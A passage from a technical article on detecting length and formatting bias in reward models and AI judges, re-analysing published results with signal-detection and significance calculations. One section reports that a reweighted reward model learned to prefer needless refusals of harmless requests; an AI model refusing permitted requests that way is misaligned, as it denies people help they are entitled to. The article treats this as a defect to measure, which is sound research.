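| Text, no decorrelation | 61.3 | 26.6 | 79 |
| Text, decorrelated | 50.5 | 52.9 | 49 |
| Audio-visual, no decorrelation | 58.2 | 32.7 | 71 |
| Audio-visual, decorrelated | 46.2 | 58.4 | 40 |

The decorrelated text judge performed at about chance everywhere. It no longer followed win rates, but nothing useful had taken their place.

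The audio-visual judge gained 25.7 points on the contradicting pairs, reaching 58.4, the highest score on them in the audit. But it picked the less successful model in roughly 58% of those pairs and, by the estimate above, in about 60% of the others, so its choice hardly depended on the label. Yang and colleagues also interpret the result as a lean against the win rates, not a recovered ability to judge content. A gain on the contradicting pairs alone is not enough to distinguish this over-correction from better judgement.

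A judge that ignores content can score anything from 0 to 100 on the contradicting pairs, but any gain there is matched by a loss on the other pairs, so its two scores should average about 50. The average fell from about 53 before decorrelation to 51 after for the text judge, and from 52 to 49 for the audio-visual judge. As measured by these labels, neither judge was very sensitive to content to begin with, and the overall drops of 10.8 and 12.0 points came mostly from the change in how they treated the more successful models.

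Yang and colleagues add that decorrelation might have removed real signs of quality that happen to vary with style.

### What a probe cannot show

A feature that predicts the labels may also track quality. In *JudgmentBench*, the length rule agrees with the intended quality of the outputs in 99.3% of comparisons, but with people's votes in about 67%. A benchmark that used intended quality as its label would look almost completely biased towards length, even though annotators' preferences had no influence on it. Because length tracks intended quality so closely, the votes are also hard to interpret, and *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that its analysis can't separate a bias towards length from a response to substance.

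Ravuru and Srivastava give a clearer case from sentiment classification, where a model must decide whether a review is positive or negative. Words such as "superb" and "excellent" predicted the label strongly, with odds ratios averaging about 5. No one would call this a bias, since reviewers use such words to express the opinion that the task measures. A probe can't show whether the length of an answer reflects its quality, as these words reflect a reviewer's opinion, or just padding.

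The 66% agreement in EmoPrefer also has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the more successful model in each pair wrote the better description 76% of the time, and annotators made random mistakes in 20% of pairs, with no bias towards any style. The labels would then agree with the win-rate rule in 65.6% of pairs, almost exactly the observed rate. About 44% of the pairs that contradicted the rule would be mislabelled, because random mistakes would make many pairs that follow the rule look like exceptions. A perfect judge would score only 56% on those contradicting pairs. The trained judges scored much lower, so random mistakes alone don't explain their results, but even an excellent judge could look weak on these pairs.

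A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 patterns on the RewardBench 2 subset on following precise instructions, and none was significant. They point out that the subset may have no surface signal, or one that their patterns could not express. A probe of length alone would have missed most of the problem in EmoPrefer.

A particular judge may not use a feature even if it predicts the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested two language models trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The strongest predictor of a contradiction in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, was a word like "always" in the first sentence paired with one like "never" in the second. When they edited out such words while keeping the meaning, neither model's predictions changed enough to count as reliance on them. Testing whether a judge relies on a feature requires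 that judge's own scores on aligned and conflicting pairs.

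## Comparing aligned and conflicting pairs

To find where a debiased judge lost accuracy, the tester runs the original and debiased judges on the same pairs, uses the target feature to split the pairs into aligned and conflicting groups, and computes each judge's accuracy on each group. The change in accuracy within each group narrows down the cause.

The tester also has to choose how close in length two responses must be to count as matched. A ratio below 1.1 is reasonable, as long as the tester chooses it before seeing any scores.

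### Reading the changes

The first row of the table describes the invented judge used earlier to estimate the size of a drop, with a content signal of 0.3 and a length bonus of 0.676. Each later row changes one or both of those numbers.

| What happened to the judge | Aligned | Conflicting | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 83.5% | 35.4% | 59.4% |
| It lost the bonus | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
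| It lost the bonus and all content signal | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Its content signal fell to 0.1 | 78.1% | 28.2% | 53.2% |
| Its signal and its bonus both fell by 0.2 | 71.8% | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| Its bonus became a penalty of 0.2 | 54.0% | 69.1% | 61.6% |

If accuracy falls on aligned pairs and rises on conflicting ones, the judge has probably stopped using the feature. But this doesn't show that it can still judge content, because the original judge did worse than chance on conflicting pairs, so a judge reduced to guessing would show the same pattern. The final accuracies distinguish the two cases. Here, accuracy on both kinds of pairs ends up at about 62% if the judge can still judge content and 50% if it is guessing.

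A drop in accuracy on both aligned and conflicting pairs suggests that debiasing removed more than the length bonus. Removing the bonus should raise accuracy on conflicting pairs, so if accuracy falls there, something else has changed. The judge may have become worse at assessing content, or it may rely less on another feature that the annotators also liked, such as formatting.

Removing only the shortcut should lower the judge's score on aligned pairs and raise it on conflicting ones. If the score falls on aligned pairs but doesn't change on conflicting ones, the judge may also have lost some content signal. In the table, the judge lost as much content signal as bonus, so the two effects cancelled on conflicting pairs. A set of conflicting pairs can also be too small to show a real gain.

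Higher accuracy on conflicting pairs than on aligned ones suggests that the judge now penalises the feature. But biased labels can produce the same pattern even when the judge doesn't penalise it. The perfect judge in the earlier example did better on conflicting pairs only because all the annotators' mistakes were in aligned pairs.

### Calculating content sensitivity and the bonus

The average of the two accuracies gives both groups equal weight, however many pairs each contains. It is a useful first check, but it rises from 59.4% to 61.8% when the invented judge loses its bonus, even though the judge is no better at judging content. Signal detection theory avoids this problem. Let $a$ and $c$ be the accuracies on aligned and conflicting pairs, and let $z$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. If a judge has content sensitivity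 $s$ and feature bonus $b$, then $z(a) = s + b$ and $z(c) = s - b$, so

$$s = \frac{z(a) + z(c)}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{z(a) - z(c)}{2}.$$

For the original invented judge, this recovers the values 0.3 and 0.676.

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The judge's evidence from content is normally distributed, with the same spread in both groups.
- Content is equally easy to judge in both groups. If the better response in aligned pairs is more obviously better, a judge with no bonus will seem to have one.
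- The bonus is the same for every pair, whether one response is slightly longer or five times as long.
- The labels are correct, or at least equally reliable in both groups. The value of $s$ measures how well the judge predicts labels, so wrong labels lower it, and wrong labels confined to aligned pairs also lower $b$.

### The WebGPT experiment

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful published case for this calculation. They trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the language model Vicuna-7B, and compared four versions, including an ordinary reward model, one trained on data balanced by length, and ODIN.

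The fourth version was their own adaptive method. Like ODIN, it learns separate scores for quality and length, but it adds an extra layer that reads only the prompt and sets how much of the length score to add back. The total score is

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y),$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight for prompt $x$. A request for a detailed explanation can therefore get a larger length bonus than a simple factual question.

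Bu and colleagues report that the ordinary model failed on 19.45% of the pairs where the longer response won and on 64.16% of those where the shorter one won, which gives accuracies of 80.55% and 35.84%. The last three columns of the table are not in their paper but follow from the failure rates and the formulas above.

| Reward model | Overall | Aligned | Conflicting | Average | Content sensitivity | Bonus |
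|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.23% | 80.55% | 35.84% | 58.2% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Balanced data | 59.06% | 55.69% | 62.79% | 59.2% | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| ODIN | 57.92% | 54.92% | 60.95% | 57.9% | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Adaptive | 63.18% | 69.51% | 53.45% | 61.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Balancing the data lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points. Content sensitivity hardly changed, but the bonus went from large to slightly negative. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 and no bonus would score 59.8% on both groups, 2.4 points below the ordinary model's overall accuracy. Removing the bonus therefore accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

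It accounts for only a little over half of ODIN's 4.3-point drop. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and no bonus, a judge would score 58.0%, almost exactly what ODIN scored, so the other 1.9 points look like collateral loss. That conclusion depends on a small difference in sensitivity, which could be due to chance.

The adaptive method's gain in sensitivity, from 0.25 to 0.30, is also uncertain, because the formula assumes a constant bonus and this method varies it by design. If the extra layer learned which prompts led annotators to choose the longer response, accuracy would rise on both groups, and this would appear in the formula as better judgement of content. It may be better judgement if those prompts called for detail, but it may also be a more precise imitation of the annotators' habits.

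The overall accuracies don't quite fit the split into aligned and conflicting pairs. Under the earlier formula for overall accuracy, they imply that aligned pairs made up 59% of the test set for the ordinary model, 53% for balancing, 50% for ODIN and 61% for the adaptive method. If all four were tested on the same pairs, these shares should be equal. The differences exaggerate the mismatch, because a tiny error changes the implied share a lot when a judge's accuracies on the two groups are close. If the share was 59% throughout, no overall accuracy is off by more than about half a point. But half a point is about a sixth of the drop after balancing, so the breakdown of the drops is approximate.

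### Removed bias or over-correction

Bu and colleagues argue instead that balancing and ODIN over-corrected, because both methods suppressed the influence of length even on prompts where it matters to users. For example, they expect people to want a longer answer to a question that begins "Explain to me like I'm five" and a short one to a question about what makes garlic spicy. On this view, the fall from 80.55% to about 55% on aligned pairs means the models became worse at judging which answer people would prefer.

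They sorted the pairs by their labels alone. They called the conflicting pairs, where the shorter response won, "length-neutral", and all the others, the aligned pairs, "length-sensitive". These names make the two groups sound like different kinds of question. But if an annotator skimmed two answers to the garlic question and picked the padded one, that pair would count as length-sensitive, and a judge that preferred the concise answer would fail on it.

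The split therefore can't decide between removed bias and over-correction, since both predict a loss on aligned pairs.

The small negative bonus after balancing also does not prove over-correction. Suppose the judge had no bonus or penalty and agreed with 62.79% of correct labels. If about 28% of the aligned labels were wrong and none of the conflicting ones were, it would score 55.69% on aligned pairs, as the balanced model did. That is a lot of wrong labels, and it would mean that the shorter response was actually better in about 57% of all pairs. Fewer wrong labels combined with a mild penalty would also fit the scores.

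Bu and colleagues have some evidence that the influence of length varies by topic. They took forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, lengthened the winning response and shortened the losing one, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. ODIN's accuracy changed less than the ordinary model's. The change in the adaptive method's accuracy followed human ratings more closely, and was larger in topics where ratings correlated more strongly with length. This shows that the method learned something about topics, but the ratings may also be biased towards length, and more so in some topics than in others.

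### Models trained with the four judges

They also used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of the model trained on the ordinary reward model. That model's responses had an average length of 261. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model won, tied or lost.

| Trained with | Average length | Aligned prompts: win / tie / lose | Conflicting prompts: win / tie / lose |
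|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting model) | 198 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 20 / 32 / 48 |
| Balanced data | 125 | 20 / 24 / 56 | 30 / 36 / 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 30 / 48 / 22 |
| Adaptive | 228 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

The overall results seem at first to support Bu and colleagues. Balancing and ODIN lost more comparisons than they won, while the adaptive method won 37% and lost 28%.

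However, GPT-4o may share the annotators' preference for long answers, and the paper doesn't describe any correction for length in these comparisons. Of the three models trained with debiased judges, the balanced model lost most often and also wrote by far the shortest responses. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model and the ODIN model wrote responses of similar length, but the starting model lost 50% of its comparisons and the ODIN model only 31%.

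The balanced model lost badly on aligned prompts and roughly drew on conflicting ones. If GPT-4o favored long answers equally on every prompt, the margins should have been similar. GPT-4o hadn't seen the annotators' labels, so the prompts may differ in how much detail they call for, as Bu and colleagues claim. Alternatively, GPT-4o and the annotators may be swayed by detail on the same prompts.

These comparisons rest on little data. The percentages within each set are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 prompts per set. If so, the adaptive method won 37 comparisons and lost 28 overall, and a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The balanced model's 25 wins and 45 losses are harder to attribute to chance, but the difference between its results on the two sets is still slightly under two standard errors.

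Bu and colleagues also tested the adaptive method on two other datasets and with two other base models. It beat the ordinary reward model in only one of these four tests. Balancing and ODIN scored lower than the ordinary model in all four, by 0.1 to 6.5 points. The gaps were smallest on RM-static, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic.

### The same split on a larger test set

Zhao and colleagues also used RM-static, and their test set is large enough for a more precise calculation. Of its 5,000 pairs, 58% were aligned. They compared an ordinary reward model against a fixed penalty per unit of length, ODIN, and their own curve-fitting method. The last two columns again come from the signal detection formulas.

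| Base model | Reward model | Aligned | Conflicting | Content sensitivity | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.72% | 56.88% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 79.76% | 59.01% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 78.61% | 59.50% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Curve fitting | 73.60% | 65.70% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.86% | 47.63% | 0.41 | 0.47 |
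| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 79.41% | 51.81% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 76.81% | 56.69% | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma2-9B | Curve fitting | 69.07% | 66.38% | 0.46 | 0.04 |

In the Qwen results, curve fitting removed about two thirds of the bonus and left content sensitivity unchanged. This clear split supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the lower score on aligned pairs did not reflect a loss of ability.

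For Gemma, sensitivity even rose. The method continues ordinary preference training while it removes the bias, so the extra training may have helped.

Zhao and colleagues also point to results outside the test set. They used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses, and GPT-4 compared the picks with responses from the starting model. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate was 72.59% with the debiased Qwen reward model, up from 68.25% with the ordinary one, and 66.68% with the debiased Gemma model, up from 62.91%. The uncorrected win rates also rose by two or three points, even though the debiased models chose shorter responses. If GPT-4 favours longer responses, that bias would have lowered the debiased models' uncorrected win rates, so their rise makes the gain more convincing than the corrected scores alone would.

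### Changing the strength of debiasing

Training several models at different debiasing strengths shows whether content sensitivity stays level as the bonus shrinks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* applied its method, DIR, to length bias at seven strengths from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1 the model behaved much like an ordinary reward model. The paper gives RM-Bench results for two of the strengths. The Easy split serves as the aligned pairs and the Hard split as the conflicting pairs.

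| Strength | Easy | Normal | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.93% | 73.59% | 47.88% | 69.35% |
| 10 | 74.85% | 71.29% | 64.41% | 70.18% |

The Hard score at strength 1 may be a misprint. The total should be the average of the three splits, as it is at strength 10, but a total of 69.35% would need a Hard score of about 45.5%. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

The higher strength has the better total but lower content sensitivity, at 0.52 compared with 0.56 to 0.59. The total rose because the style bonus fell from about 0.65 to 0.15. RM-Bench has as many aligned as conflicting comparisons, so any style bonus lowers accuracy there, and removing it can more than offset a real loss of content sensitivity. Accuracy also fell by 2.3 points on the Normal split, where the two responses have the same style and removing the bonus should have made little difference.

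The paper attributes the lower Easy score to removing too much of the bias. Yet at strength 10 the model still scored higher on Easy than on Hard, so the debiasing hadn't reversed its style bias. Because accuracy on RewardBench drops at high strengths, anyone choosing a strength by overall accuracy would pick 10 on RM-Bench but reject it on RewardBench.

The same correction strength can also affect models very differently. The length correction that made FsfairX penalise rich style had a milder effect on GRM, the other reward model that Shinoda and colleagues tested with the same settings. GRM's score fell from 86.68% to 69.52% on Easy and rose from 45.68% to 66.96% on Hard. Its bonus fell from 0.61 to 0.04, which left it almost exactly neutral, while its sensitivity fell only from 0.50 to 0.47.

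### How much could be chance

If a judge gets a share $a$ of $n$ pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. At 60% accuracy, the interval is roughly ±10 points for 100 pairs and ±2 points for 2,400. Each subset in a split has a wider interval than the full set, and the smaller subset has the widest.

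Comparing two such intervals wastes information when both judges were scored on the same pairs. Most pairs are right for both judges or wrong for both, and these tell us nothing about which judge is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If $l$ pairs went from right to wrong after debiasing and $g$ went from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\frac{l - g}{\sqrt{l + g}},$$

and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance.

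Papers seldom publish $l$ and $g$, but separate accuracy figures for aligned and conflicting pairs put a lower limit on their sum. In the Qwen results of Zhao and colleagues, accuracy fell by 7.12 points on about 2,900 aligned pairs, so at least 206 went from right to wrong. It rose by 8.82 points on about 2,100 conflicting pairs, so at least 185 went from wrong to right. The ordinary and debiased models therefore disagreed on at least 391 pairs. The overall loss was about 20 pairs, and $20/\sqrt{391}$ is about 1, so the drop in overall accuracy could easily be chance. The changes within each group are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Even if the two models had disagreed on 1,000 of the aligned pairs, a net loss of 206 would make the same ratio about 6.5.

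For content sensitivity, the simplest approach is a bootstrap. The tester draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the change in $s$ between the two judges. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval for the change. Drawing prompts is safer than drawing pairs, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent.

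Bu and colleagues don't give the size of their test set. If they held out a tenth of WebGPT's 19,600 pairs, each sensitivity in their experiment would have a standard error of about 0.03. The fall in the bonus from 0.61 to −0.09 would then be much too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.20 could be due to chance.

None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. Reward models trained with the same method but different random seeds can differ in accuracy, so attributing a small change in sensitivity to debiasing requires several runs of each method.

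Small subsets are the biggest problem when a paper tests many features at once. Shinoda and colleagues propose CIRM, a method that needs no retraining. It finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with a surface feature, then fixes their activity at its median value so that these neurons no longer respond to the feature. They applied it to five features together: length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They report better accuracy on RewardBench's conflicting pairs for several features, without the usual loss on aligned pairs.

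These gains are tiny. For length, accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from 77.93% to 78.02% for FsfairX and from 89.34% to 89.42% for GRM. These percentages are consistent with a subset of 1,210 conflicting pairs, which would mean each model judged only one more pair correctly.

The method appeared to fail for paragraphs, because accuracy rose on aligned pairs and fell on conflicting ones, as it would if the judge had come to favour paragraphs more. Shinoda and colleagues say that they did not expect this and suggest that the changes for different features may interfere with each other. But the falls on conflicting pairs, from 75.63% to 74.91% for FsfairX and from 90.68% to 89.61% for GRM, fit losses of two and three pairs out of 279. Even if only three pairs changed, all from right to wrong, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely.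 It takes six changes, all in the same direction, to bring that probability below 5%.

The conflicting subset for bold text seems to have had only three pairs. FsfairX ranked two of them correctly both before and after the change. The exact 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is 9% to 99%.

Other results suggest that the method hardly affected FsfairX. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose slightly on Easy and fell slightly on Hard, the opposite of what debiasing should do. When Shinoda and colleagues used the model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, the best was longer than the worst for 63.19% of prompts before debiasing and 63.35% after. For GRM, where the method altered about eleven times as many neurons, that share fell from 54.85% to 51.71%.

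## Using matched pairs and controlled rewrites to find real losses

When both responses in a pair have the same amount of the target feature, a judge adds the same bonus to both scores, so it cancels out. The invented judge from the earlier sections would therefore get 61.8% of matched pairs right with or without its length bonus. If its content signal fell from 0.3 to 0.1, its accuracy on them would fall to 54.0%. Removing the bias can't explain a drop on matched pairs, so they are the most direct test for collateral loss.

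Labels on matched pairs are also more trustworthy in one respect, because annotators who prefer long answers can't act on that preference when both answers are equally long.

The paper that introduced RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong copy's score to 4.66. The model ranks the matched pair correctly, by a margin of 0.01, but ranks the longer wrong answer above the correct one. Removing the 0.19 points added by the extra clause would fix the second ranking without affecting the first. A debiasing method that also made the model less sensitive to the difference between the two words could reverse the first ranking.

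### Selecting pairs or rewriting them

The easiest way to get matched pairs is to select them from an existing test set, but there may not be many. Wang and colleagues trained on 74,508 preference pairs, and the responses differed by fewer than 30 words in only 23% of them. A test set of 2,000 pairs with the same share would contain about 460 matched pairs. If a model scored 65% accuracy on those, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4 points.

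The selected pairs may also be unrepresentative. They might come mostly from prompts with short factual answers, or from similar responses that are hard to choose between. Matching on one feature also does not control for the others. In EmoPrefer, which model wrote each description still predicted the labels even among pairs with similar lengths.

The tester can instead rewrite responses to change the feature and keep the content the same. The tester can then make an aligned, a conflicting and a matched version of each pair. All three groups have the same prompts and underlying answers, so differences in accuracy can't come from some prompts being harder than others.

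Rewrites can also measure a feature bonus without any labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, studied the preference of reward models for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. They had a language model write a response in Markdown, $y^{md}$, then remove only the markup to get a plain version, $y^{pl}$. The difference between the two scores for a prompt $x$,

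$$\Delta(x) = f(x, y^{md}) - f(x, y^{pl}),$$

is the bonus for formatting on that prompt. A tester can compare its average before and after debiasing, then use labelled pairs to check whether the judge can still assess content.

### The design of RM-Bench

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response. How the two differ depends on the domain. The last column shows the average length of the detailed plain-text versions in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

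| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected response | Tokens, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | a factual error inserted on purpose | 351 / 406 |
| Maths | 529 | a wrong answer | 500 / 504 |
| Code | 228 | failed tests | 628 / 623 |
| Safety | 441 | harmful content, or refusal of a harmless request | 172 / 183 |

These labels don't depend on which response an annotator liked better, so a preference for long answers had little chance to influence them. Annotators checked the facts in the chat responses, and the code and maths labels came from tests and known solutions.

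Liu and colleagues used the original responses, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written, as the detailed Markdown versions. They then had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make detailed plain-text versions, and summarise those to make concise ones. The Easy, Normal and Hard splits described earlier each contain three of the nine resulting style pairings, and the pairings with matching styles are in Normal.

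Averaging three pairings loses some information, because Easy and Hard combine the effects of length and formatting. Comparing a detailed plain response with a detailed Markdown one isolates formatting, and comparing a concise response with a detailed plain one isolates length. If a judge has stopped rewarding length but still rewards formatting, the separate pairings will show this more clearly than the three averages.

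RM-Bench's matched pairs share a style but can differ in length. In chat, the incorrect detailed responses are about 16% longer on average than the correct ones. A judge with a length bonus is therefore at a slight disadvantage on many Normal chat pairs, and removing the bonus could raise its accuracy enough to hide a small collateral loss. In maths and code, the lengths are much closer.

### One reward model on three splits

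The method that Wang and colleagues tested, patterning, starts from an estimate of how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on each RM-Bench split. These estimates form a matrix $\hat\chi$, with one row per split and one column per training pair. The developer chooses a target, $d\mu$, which lists the desired change in each loss. The weight of training pair $j$ is then

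$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The main target was $(2, -1, -2)$, which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser and used the size of the weight.

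They then retrained the reward model, which is based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with the new weights. They averaged the results over five random seeds and gave standard errors for the changes.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 ± 1.4 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 ± 1.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 ± 0.4 |
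| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 ± 0.4 |

Accuracy would fall by 14 points on a benchmark made only of Easy pairs and rise by 14 on one made only of Hard pairs. It would fall by 2.7 points with 60% Easy and 40% Hard pairs, and by 5.5 with 70% Easy and 30% Hard. The Normal split shows that the model's ability to judge content changed far less than an Easy-only benchmark would suggest.

But the Normal score did fall, by more than three standard errors. It also fell by 1.3 points in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B when Wang and colleagues trained them with the same weights. The standard errors measure variation between training runs, not how much the result would vary with a new set of test prompts.

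### The loss that the average hid

The results by domain show where the Normal score fell. Wang and colleagues split the safety prompts into harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
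| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

In chat, almost all of the change came from removing bias. Easy and Hard accuracy converged at about 66%, and Normal accuracy didn't fall. In code, the method had almost no effect, and the original style bias remained.

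On harmless requests, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy pairs and by 16.8 on Normal pairs. These requests make up about 9% of the RM-Bench average, because the four domains have equal weight and harmless requests are the smaller part of one domain. They therefore lowered the overall Normal score by 1.5 points (9% of 16.8), which accounts for the whole overall Normal drop, since the changes in the other domains cancelled out.

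A milder target made the problem even harder to see in the overall scores. In a single training run, it raised overall Normal accuracy by 0.6 points and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 0.2, while Normal accuracy on harmless requests fell by 11.0.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs that resembled the failing test pairs. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I cannot help" and found 2,112 pairs in which only the loser was a refusal and the winner had more than twice as many words. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the full dataset. The weight was negative for 27% of them, which swapped their labels and taught the retrained model to prefer the refusal.

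Length explains only about 60% of the reduction in weight, since other pairs with equally lopsided lengths had an average weight of 0.56. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and almost all of those involved harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues then set the weights of these pairs back to 1, left the other weights unchanged and retrained the model with five seeds. The Easy loss on harmless requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the Normal loss from 16.8 to 4.5. The Hard split still gained 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the low weights caused most of the collapse.

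The Normal pairs in this group may not be well matched in length, because full answers tend to be longer than refusals even in the same style. Some of the 16.8-point loss could come from a new penalty on length rather than a reduced ability to recognize harmless requests. The loss is real either way, because a needless refusal is the worse response even when it is shorter. The RewardBench 2 average would not have revealed this loss, since it fell by 1.4 points both with and without the repair.

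### A finer target and a method without retraining

Wang and colleagues also tried a target with fifteen parts, one for each split of each of the five groups in the table above. For every group, they raised the Easy loss, lowered the Hard loss and aimed to leave the Normal loss unchanged. The next table compares the changes in accuracy, in points, with those from four other interventions.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
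|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part target | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Three-part target, refusal pairs restored | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen-part target | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Weights based on length alone (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |
| SteerRM on Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | not reported |

With the fifteen-part target, overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7 points and the collapse on harmless requests disappeared, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by three times as much as before. RM-Bench was used both to define this target and to measure its success, so a stable Normal score is weaker evidence here than it would be for a method developed without the benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a better check, though not a fully independent one, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their targets. Rejected responses tend to be longer in at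 least two RewardBench 2 subsets, so the removal of length bias does not obviously explain the fall. A tester would need the results for each subset to investigate further.

The length-only weights show why matched pairs aren't enough on their own. After that training run, the model scored 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard, so it had gone from favouring rich style to penalising it. Normal accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. Matched pairs can't reveal this over-correction because a style penalty applies equally to both responses and cancels out, as a style bonus would.

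Sun and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activations instead of its training data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 500 pairs of Markdown and plain responses to find features that were consistently more active for Markdown. They then set the ten strongest to zero and rebuilt the activations without them, leaving the reward model's parameters unchanged.

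Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on the Hard split by an average of 7.3 points. Tulu-3-8B-RM, shown in the table, had the largest gain. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, another of the six, accuracy fell by 5.0 points on Easy and 0.8 on Normal but rose by 9.2 on Hard.

The Normal results matter for this method because rebuilding the activations itself causes damage. In the layers that Sun and colleagues used, passing the activations through the autoencoder shifted the reward model's scores by roughly 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. Those shifts could have disrupted the ranking of responses with the same style, but the small changes on Normal pairs suggest that they mostly didn't.

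### Models that score style separately

A multi-objective reward model scores a response separately on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity, then combines the scores into one. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two such models with seven that output only a single score. The first row of the table shows the average for the seven single-score models.

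| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven single-score models | 85.1% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 82.5% | 70.8% | 50.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker Easy results to a penalty on style. They write the difference between the combined scores of the two responses as

$$\Delta r = \sum_{k} w_k\,\Delta h_k + w_{\text{verb}}\,\Delta h_{\text{verb}} + w_{\text{comp}}\,\Delta h_{\text{comp}},$$

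where the sum covers correctness, helpfulness and coherence, and the last two terms cover verbosity and complexity. If the last two weights are negative, a correct answer in the richer style loses points for being long and complex, and may end up below a concise wrong one.

Such a penalty would lower accuracy on Easy pairs and raise it on Hard ones, which fits the table. But the gaps are only a few points and come from two models. Both models still scored much higher on Easy than on Hard, ArmoRM by 32.4 points and Nemotron by 24.9, so any penalty offset only part of a larger style bonus.

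Zhang and colleagues' experiment is also hard to reconcile with a penalty on complexity. They trained a multi-objective model and compared the attribute scores of the responses in each pair. On Easy pairs that the model ranked correctly, the correct response scored an average of 1.12 higher on complexity, compared with only 0.40 higher on those it ranked incorrectly. A penalty should produce the opposite pattern, unless the attribute scores rise and fall together.

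A style penalty can't directly explain the lower Normal scores either, because the styles match. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise is the cause. In their model, the difference in verbosity scores on Normal pairs averaged zero but had a variance of 0.55, so the model often scored one of two similar responses as wordier. If the verbosity score counts towards the total, these random errors will reverse some close rankings. A noisy style score can therefore lower accuracy on matched pairs even if the judge scores correctness as well as before.

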